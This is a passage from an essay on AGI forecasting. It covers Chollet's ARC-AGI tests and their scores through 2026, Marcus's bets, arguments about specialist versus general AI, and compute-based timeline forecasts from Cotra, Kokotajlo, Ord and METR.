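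Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, a system's score on one task is

G / (P + E).

P is what the system knew about the task at the start, E is what it learned from practice, and G is how far the task forces it to go beyond both. The system's intelligence is its average score, G/(P + E), over a stated range of tasks, all learned to the same standard. Suppose two players know equally little about a new card game (P = 10, in arbitrary units) and each round adds 1 to E. One plays well after 20 rounds, and the other reaches the same skill after 20,000. The first scores G/30 and the second G/20,010, which is about 1/670 of the first player's score.

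Nobody can calculate such scores exactly, because Chollet measured knowledge by the length of the shortest computer program that contains it, and no general procedure can find that length. The definition is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

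The definition alone does not imply that general AI is far off. To reach that conclusion, Chollet also needed the claim that deep learning generalises only near its training data, so that scaling it up increases skill but not efficiency. He presented this claim as what the evidence suggested at the time, and allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might do better.

### The ARC-AGI tests

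Chollet built a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The solver gets a new first grid and has to draw the second exactly. Every task has a different rule, and the rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Some tasks stay private so that developers can't prepare for them.

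*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of tasks in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average person scored 60 percent. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and how to win, and they score higher if they use fewer actions.

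The 2026 scores for the first two tests come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for ARC-AGI-1 up to 2024.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | about $200 per task, by a later estimate |
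| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – |
| | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside a program by the company Poetiq | 54% | $30 per task |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
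| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's setup | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2, OpenAI's setup | 100% | – |

ARC Prize reported the costs for December 2025, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the spring score. It took five years for a model to score above 75 percent on the first test. Models passed 90 percent on the second within about sixteen months and on the third within six months.

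Chollet was largely right about pretraining. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly increased the scale of pretraining, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five points. Scores jumped with models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet called the result of one such model, o3, "surprising and important", but still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". This counts against the view that larger text predictors would be enough. But Sutton's lesson still holds, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also general methods that use a lot of compute.

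The most important result for Chollet's argument is about efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

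People were still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for about a thousand attempts. Chollet's definition can include such costs, but its main measure is experience, and Astra needed less experience within each game than people did.

### Did developers buy the ARC scores?

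The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI's setup produced much of Astra's score. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's setup, well above its best score in the standard one.

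This is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard setup. It is a weaker reason to dismiss Astra's score, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report them along with the cost.

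Developers may have aimed their training at the tests, which is harder to rule out. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's solver as specialised for ARC-AGI, although the company says the system behind it is general. A laboratory could also invent thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, which would be buying skill in Chollet's sense even if the final tasks remained secret.

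In 2019 Chollet thought that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this claim highly speculative and warned that the test might have unintelligent shortcuts. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner reached 91.25 percent. These results support his warning, because systems built for a contest can evidently do well at ARC puzzles without being able to do much else.

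The results refute the prediction that systems based on deep learning could not learn unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people. They don't refute Chollet's definition, and ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and clear goals. A stronger test would be a long, messy job that no developer had prepared for. If a model could learn many different jobs of this kind, each with the same instruction and practice as a new employee, it would be hard to defend the claim that AI systems only have skill that developers produced with data.

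### Marcus's predictions

Marcus kept his diagnosis from before GPT-3 and applied it to language models. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in Nautilus magazine in March 2022, he argued that larger models were more fluent but still could not be trusted. His premises are that networks are dependable only on inputs that resemble their training data, that they will always encounter other inputs, and that more data extends the range they can handle but never covers everything. He concludes that pure deep learning will always fail unexpectedly on some inputs, and that reliable general AI also needs explicit symbols and rules.

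The argument is hard to test as it stands, because one can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar. To his credit, Marcus has also made claims that people can check. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. He later bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten tasks he had listed by the end of 2027.

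| Claim or task | State of things in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be close to diminishing returns (essay, 2022) | Wrong about ability in general, though many later gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Scaling falters on reasoning and common sense (essay, 2022) | Mostly overtaken |
| Scaling falters on truthfulness (essay, 2022) | Partly right, since models still invent facts |
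| AI will not turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check (Musk bet) | In serious trouble, after AI wrote millions of lines of checked proof |
| AI will not be a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen (Musk bet) | Still standing |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it (Brundage bet) | Achieved for the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but "almost any" game is a much higher bar |

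SimpleBench offers a small example of AI progress on common sense. It is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday problems on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent. The SimpleBench Team's website used to say that people outperformed every model, including the best, which scored 81.9 percent, but the team has since crossed that sentence out.

Marcus's claims about the reliability of AI systems have held up much better than his claims about their abilities. In 2025 he drew attention to "The Illusion of Thinking", in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The models did well with few disks but failed completely with ten, even when the researchers supplied the method. One might expect a system that had learned the method to apply it to any number of disks.

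The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model with a 99.9 percent chance of getting each move right would complete them all only 36 percent of the time, so failing to solve the puzzle does not prove that the model lacks the rule. Similarly, most people know how to do long multiplication but would make a mistake somewhere in a thousand sums. Critics also found that models could write a correct program for the puzzle.

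Sensitivity to wording is more awkward for the models' defenders. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded school mathematics problems from a standard test and gave them to 21 models. The median model failed at least one new wording of 18 percent of the problems it had originally solved. It also solved at least one new wording of 64 percent of the problems it had originally failed, though there were far fewer of these. Many of the failures therefore came from unreliable use of an ability that the model had.

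nostalgebraist had given an explanation for such behaviour in 2021. He suspected that language models store huge numbers of worked examples in compressed form and blend the ones that resemble the prompt. On this account GPT-3 could often sort a short list because it had stored many programming tutorials, not because it had learned how to sort. One can compress a mathematics book without understanding it, so a model could appear to reason about more things than it grasped. He conceded that at a large enough scale a model would have to learn the real procedures or stop improving, but he doubted that transformers were well suited to learning them.

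### Hard proofs and easy questions

By late 2026 models had done things that are hard to describe as blending stored examples. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

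No training text contained either proof. Marcus could reply that every step resembled something in the training data. That may be true, but then a system can get from familiar steps to results that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and being confined to its training distribution is not much of a limit. A stronger reply is that in mathematics a computer can reject bad steps, so an unreliable system can try again until it succeeds. The checker is a program of explicit symbols and rules, and Marcus had called for combining a network with such a program. Alpöge also guided the approach until late in the work. So the proofs show that these systems can produce something new, but they don't show that a network working alone is reliable.

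Ability at hard problems also turned out to be a poor guide to ability at easy ones. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. Much of the trouble in that case came from the setup, since enabling two settings tripled the scores.

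Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied the gap systematically in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The team at Google wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and ran 18 models on them several times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent at 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

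These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Small error rates also compound, so a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89 percent of the time. But the exam shows that models which help to prove famous theorems still get some questions wrong that a child could answer.

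The failures would also have to be permanent to support Marcus, and the evidence for that is mixed. Each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family of questions, so no kind of question in the exam was completely beyond them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave two versions of GPT-6 the same 25 solvable engineering problems several times. Sol solved only 16 in all three runs, while Astra solved all 25 every time, so consistency can differ a lot between models of the same generation.

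Marcus's case is strongest on vision. Visual errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the Google exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses using 2,876 questions about things that people see easily. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tried to estimate how much error would remain if models kept growing. It fitted curves to the errors of five series of models that take both images and text, and extended the curves to unlimited model size and image detail.

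| Type of task | Error falls to almost zero | Error levels off at 20 percent or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72% of fits | 20% of fits |
| Reasoning | 53% of fits | 33% of fits |

According to these fits, scale would remove most errors but leave a substantial minority. But the fits are based on the assumption that developers only enlarge the same kind of model, and a new training method could change where the curves level off. To refute Marcus outright, a network without outside checkers would have to perform a new kind of task as dependably as a careful person, however the instructions were worded. Somebody would have to name the task in advance, and no developer could have trained for it. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly meet this standard. Reworded school mathematics should be much easier, but the median model still failed at it.

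### Should AI be general at all?

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, accepted the bitter lesson but denied that general intelligence is a sensible goal. They argued that people are not general either. Evolution equipped us for certain tasks, and we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example was Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. Chollet had similarly pointed out that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest known rules at finding the longest route.

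Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points are correct. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general", and worries about AGI don't depend on a system being able to solve every conceivable problem.

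The more substantial argument, for specialization, is that the best AI systems will be specialists because resources are limited and a system that devotes them all to one task will beat one that spreads them over many. Goldfeder and colleagues support it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem.

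Suppose, for example, that a program has to guess the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and every possible sequence is equally likely. After any beginning, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. Every method of guessing is therefore right half the time, whether it looks for patterns or tosses a coin.

The theorem's crucial assumption, that all sequences are equally likely, does not hold in the real world. Fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of all files of a given length can be shortened by k or more binary digits. An ordinary compression program shortens a million characters of English, or 8 million digits, by more than half. If all files were equally likely, one that shrank this much would turn up less than once in about 2^4,000,000 tries. Real text is highly structured, and a method that exploits common structure can do well on all the problems people care about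 while doing badly on random ones. Chollet had made the same qualification in 2019, writing that the tasks relevant to our universe do not follow the uniform distribution that the theorem assumes.

Under the theorem, specialists also have no advantage over broad systems. A protein specialist does better than chance because proteins have structure, and a broad model can exploit the structure of both proteins and English. Whether it does so as well as two specialists depends on transfer, interference and cost, which the theorem doesn't cover.

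The point about limited resources does not need the theorem, but it assumes that tasks have little in common. Suppose each task needs s units of resources for learning that all the tasks share, such as understanding instructions, and d units for learning of its own. Then n specialists need n(s + d) units, and one broad system needs s + nd. If s is 100, d is 1 and there are 50 tasks, the specialists need 5,050 units and the broad system needs 150. If s is close to zero, the broad system loses this advantage, and any interference between tasks favours the specialists. Folding proteins and folding laundry, the example that Goldfeder and colleagues use, probably share very little, while proving theorems, writing programs and drafting contracts share much more.

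AlphaFold is their best evidence, because a system built for one scientific task achieved what no broad system could at the time. Results on ARC-AGI are evidence against their argument. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the best systems in the 2026 contests, built for those tests, scored 91.25 and 72.56 percent. The comparison is not quite fair to the specialized systems, which had to run offline and faced different hidden tasks. The argument would be refuted if broad models matched the best specialized systems in most fields in a series of comparisons at equal compute.

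Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's older objection to models that write one token after another: even a small risk of error at each token makes a long enough answer almost certain to be wrong. This objection leaves out error correction. Models can produce work as long as the Riemann proof because they, or the programs they use, find and correct mistakes along the way. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, the whole proof would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts.

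Even if specialist systems outperform general ones, that would not make AI less dangerous. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system would be at least as capable as the AGI that Bostrom warned about, whether it was one network or many specialists working together.

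## How the scaling hypothesis changed forecasts of when

Brooks thought AGI was far off because it needed ideas that nobody had yet, and nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Under the scaling hypothesis, what is missing is mostly compute, and people can measure compute and extrapolate its growth. In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, called the hypothesis "easily the most important" one for AI forecasting. He added that, as far as he could tell, its main effect on people in AI safety was to make it more fashionable to expect AGI soon.

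### From an unknown idea to a sum

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the calculation, researchers who adopt it have in effect tripled their compute. Suppose that the largest training run so far used C₀ of effective compute, that general AI needs R, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is then

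t = log(R / C₀) / log g.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 15-fold a year.

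R and C₀ have to be in the same units, and the best-known forecasts state R in terms of 2020 algorithms. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Five years of better algorithms multiply that by 3⁵ = 243, which gives a C₀ of roughly 10²⁹ for mid-2025. The last column of the table assumes that companies stopped raising their spending in mid-2025, so only cheaper chips and better algorithms contribute to g, which falls to about 4.

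| Compute needed, with 2020 algorithms | Date if g = 15 | Date if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP | early 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | mid-2030 | mid-2035 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | early 2033 | mid-2040 |

Changing the requirement, R, by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by two and a half years at the current rate of growth and by five years at the slower one. So two people can disagree that much about R and still expect general AI in the same decade if growth continues, but R matters much more if it doesn't.

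C₀ is itself uncertain. Epoch estimates that better algorithms halve the necessary compute every 5 to 14 months, and over five years the reductions implied by the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 200. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes the scaling hypothesis, so it can't be evidence for it. If general AI needs an idea that no amount of compute will supply, R is effectively infinite and the formula gives no date.

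### Two early forecasts from hardware

Moravec's 1998 forecast was an early version of this calculation. He compared the retina with computer vision programs and judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴. He then extended the trend in prices to find when an affordable machine would reach that speed, and arrived at the 2020s.

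Moravec was right about hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $1,600 in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second, and its 2025 successor performs about 10¹⁴. But Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second was for running a mind, not training one. A machine of that speed would need 100 years to train GPT-3.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. It argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that this would stop in the short term, but the trend stopped almost at once. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train. Had the trend continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have been over 500 times bigger, but Gwern noted that GPT-3 took only about twice as much. Growth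 of fivefold a year is still very fast, but anyone who had put the 2018 figure into the formula would have got dates far too early.

### Biological anchors

The most detailed calculation of this kind is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Shah thought her method implicitly assumed the scaling hypothesis.

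She estimated R from six biological quantities, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds). The largest is the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Three anchors in between assume a network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and use scaling trends to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback, which could be a second for predicting a word or months for running a research project. The last anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate the number of parameters.

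Cotra divided her probability among these anchors, giving 65 percent to the three neural network anchors and reserving 10 percent for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount a company or government would pay for one training run. Her median date was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that AI could destroy humanity, criticized the method in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" (2021). He objected that brains and computers work so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much compute one needs from how much the other uses. The objection has some force, since the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude and Cotra had to choose their weights by judgement. But it means the estimate could be too early or too late, and without any anchors we would have no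 better reason to expect general AI in 2100 than in 2030.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040, partly because she thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, since it could then develop the remaining capabilities. She had also become less convinced that training would require long, slow tasks.

It is too early to check either date, but we can check some of the inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary compute every two to three years, about a fourfold reduction between 2020 and 2025. Epoch's estimate implies a reduction of roughly 200-fold. That error made her dates too late, regardless of whether the anchors are sound.

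### Twelve orders of magnitude

In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on forecasting at OpenAI, separated the key premise from the rest of Cotra's model. In "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), he asked whether the ideas people had in 2020 would have been enough for transformative AI if everyone had suddenly had a trillion times as much compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so in this scenario its successor could have used 3 × 10³⁵.

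Kokotajlo thought it very probably would, and described five projects that someone might try:

- training one enormous agent on every available video game and on text as well
- scaling up GPT-3 and organising many copies of it into something like a bureaucracy
- rerunning evolution with simulated creatures
- designing machines by trial and error inside very detailed physics simulations
- scanning a human brain and adjusting the simulation until it behaves properly

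Only one of the five has to work, so a person who expects AGI in 2100 has to explain why all of them would fail, or why the world won't get that much effective compute for most of a century.

The thought experiment also affects near-term forecasts. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that twelve orders of magnitude are enough but has no idea which one will be decisive. Spreading the 80 percent evenly puts 40 percent within the first six. By the estimates above, developers had covered about five and a half of the twelve by mid-2025, and at the current rate they would cover the rest by about the end of 2030.

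Nobody can run the experiment, so people's answers mostly reflect what they already thought of scaling. Marcus would presumably say that a trillion times as much compute still would not make a network reliable on unfamiliar input. But the question does help identify where people disagree. In 2015, Ng answered no to a milder version of it, which was about 40 more years of faster computers.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

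"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, relied less on a fixed requirement. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In the formula, g keeps rising because AI does more and more of the work of finding better algorithms. The story described a possible fast path. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and Lifland's was later.

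The scenario's early predictions overestimated the pace of progress. It had AI agents scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which they repair faults in real software. According to a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score was about 75 percent when GPT-5 came out that August, up from 64 percent when the scenario appeared. The team later graded its predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

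At the end of 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Then AI progress picked up, and in spring 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Revisions this large within twelve months suggest that no one can rely much on a particular year. Still, all of the revised dates fall far short of Ng's hundreds of years.

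### What AI researchers said when asked

AI Impacts, the group that wrote up Etzioni's survey, has also run much larger ones. It asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table shows the year by which each had a 50 percent chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

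| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people and for machines doing every occupation were 69 years apart. They should have been close, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. People also gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent than when asked for the chance for a particular year.

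GPT-3 came out between the first two surveys, and the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved only one year earlier. It moved another 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT came out. This pattern fits Gwern's complaint in 2020 that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and didn't learn from failed predictions. A less harsh explanation is that most of them work on particular problems and pay attention to general systems only when they start to use one.

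Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. The median forecast was that AI would take about 43 years, until about 2059, to autonomously prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Ten years later, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof does not exactly meet the survey's definition, but the median forecast now looks decades too late. Those who see the surveys as expert support for a long delay have to account for large errors like this one, which were on the cautious side.

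### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. In 2024 Epoch AI examined what might stop this growth before 2030 and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Electricity was the tightest limit. The supply of advanced chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the supply of data about 2 × 10³⁰, though all these estimates were very rough.

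A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's, whereas fivefold annual growth from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 would produce one about 7,000 times as large. If power does limit training runs to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP around the start of 2032 instead of in 2030. The delay is short, but growth would be much slower afterwards. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test them.

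Money is also a limit, since Epoch expected such a run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But people have underestimated what companies will pay. Gwern estimated in 2020 that scaling up GPT-3 a hundredfold would cost at most about a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did, and complained that many researchers found even this absurd. But he also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

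Because of these limits, compute-based forecasts put the highest chance of reaching general AI in the years when compute is growing fastest, which end around 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the remaining orders of magnitude of compute will take much longer, and someone who expected it in 2029 may have to change the forecast to the 2040s.

Toby Ord offered a different reason in October 2025, based on graphs that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. When a model used 100 times as much compute for each answer, its score on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, rose from about 20 to 80 percent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. The second slope is half as steep, so getting from 20 to 80 percent by training would take 100² = 10,000 times as much compute.

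Ord then compared this with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that the same gain takes 1,000 times as much compute at answer time. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, means it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning had until then added little to total training compute, but only because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, raising reinforcement learning from 0.01 to 0.1 units increases the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units, or 5.5 times as much. Ord concluded that one more jump for little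 extra compute might be possible, and that progress would then depend mainly on letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. He thought this lengthened timelines.

The arithmetic is sound, but the slopes come from a few graphs of one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The slopes also describe particular training recipes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had found that a better recipe can change both the slope and the ceiling, and developers have had a strong incentive to look for one. A year later the slowdown had not appeared, and on most measures AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

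### How long a task can AI do?

Much of the evidence for that comes from METR, a nonprofit group in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Compute is an input, and a forecast also needs some measure of what it buys. METR uses the time that a skilled person would need for a task. For each model it fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time, p is the chance that the model succeeds, β is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the chance is one half. METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how hard a task is and not how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people.

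GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but at 80 percent reliability it was 25 minutes. The same curve would give a horizon of about half a minute at 99 percent reliability, although METR has too few very short tasks to measure this properly. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks about as long as its horizon, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that AI systems may not have improved as much at tasks whose results are hard to check.

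Even people who follow these trends closely have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous record holder.

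But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so few tasks remained that could show where its limit lay. David Rein of METR warned people to take the noise in the estimate seriously, according to Understanding AI. METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

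Two outside analyses tested how much this matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could move any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that multiplying a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. For AI systems, 2-minute tasks were almost as hard as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked on METR's graph.

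If the 12-hour figure is taken at face value, a month of work, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach it in about May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or about May 2028 if it doubles every seven. It is harder to say what a model with that horizon could do in an ordinary job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its timings are for people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it.

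METR published a larger test in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that required judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

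### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own work, which is a harder test than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts a 79 percent success rate in monitoring training runs with a 75 percent failure rate in writing complex code for running models.

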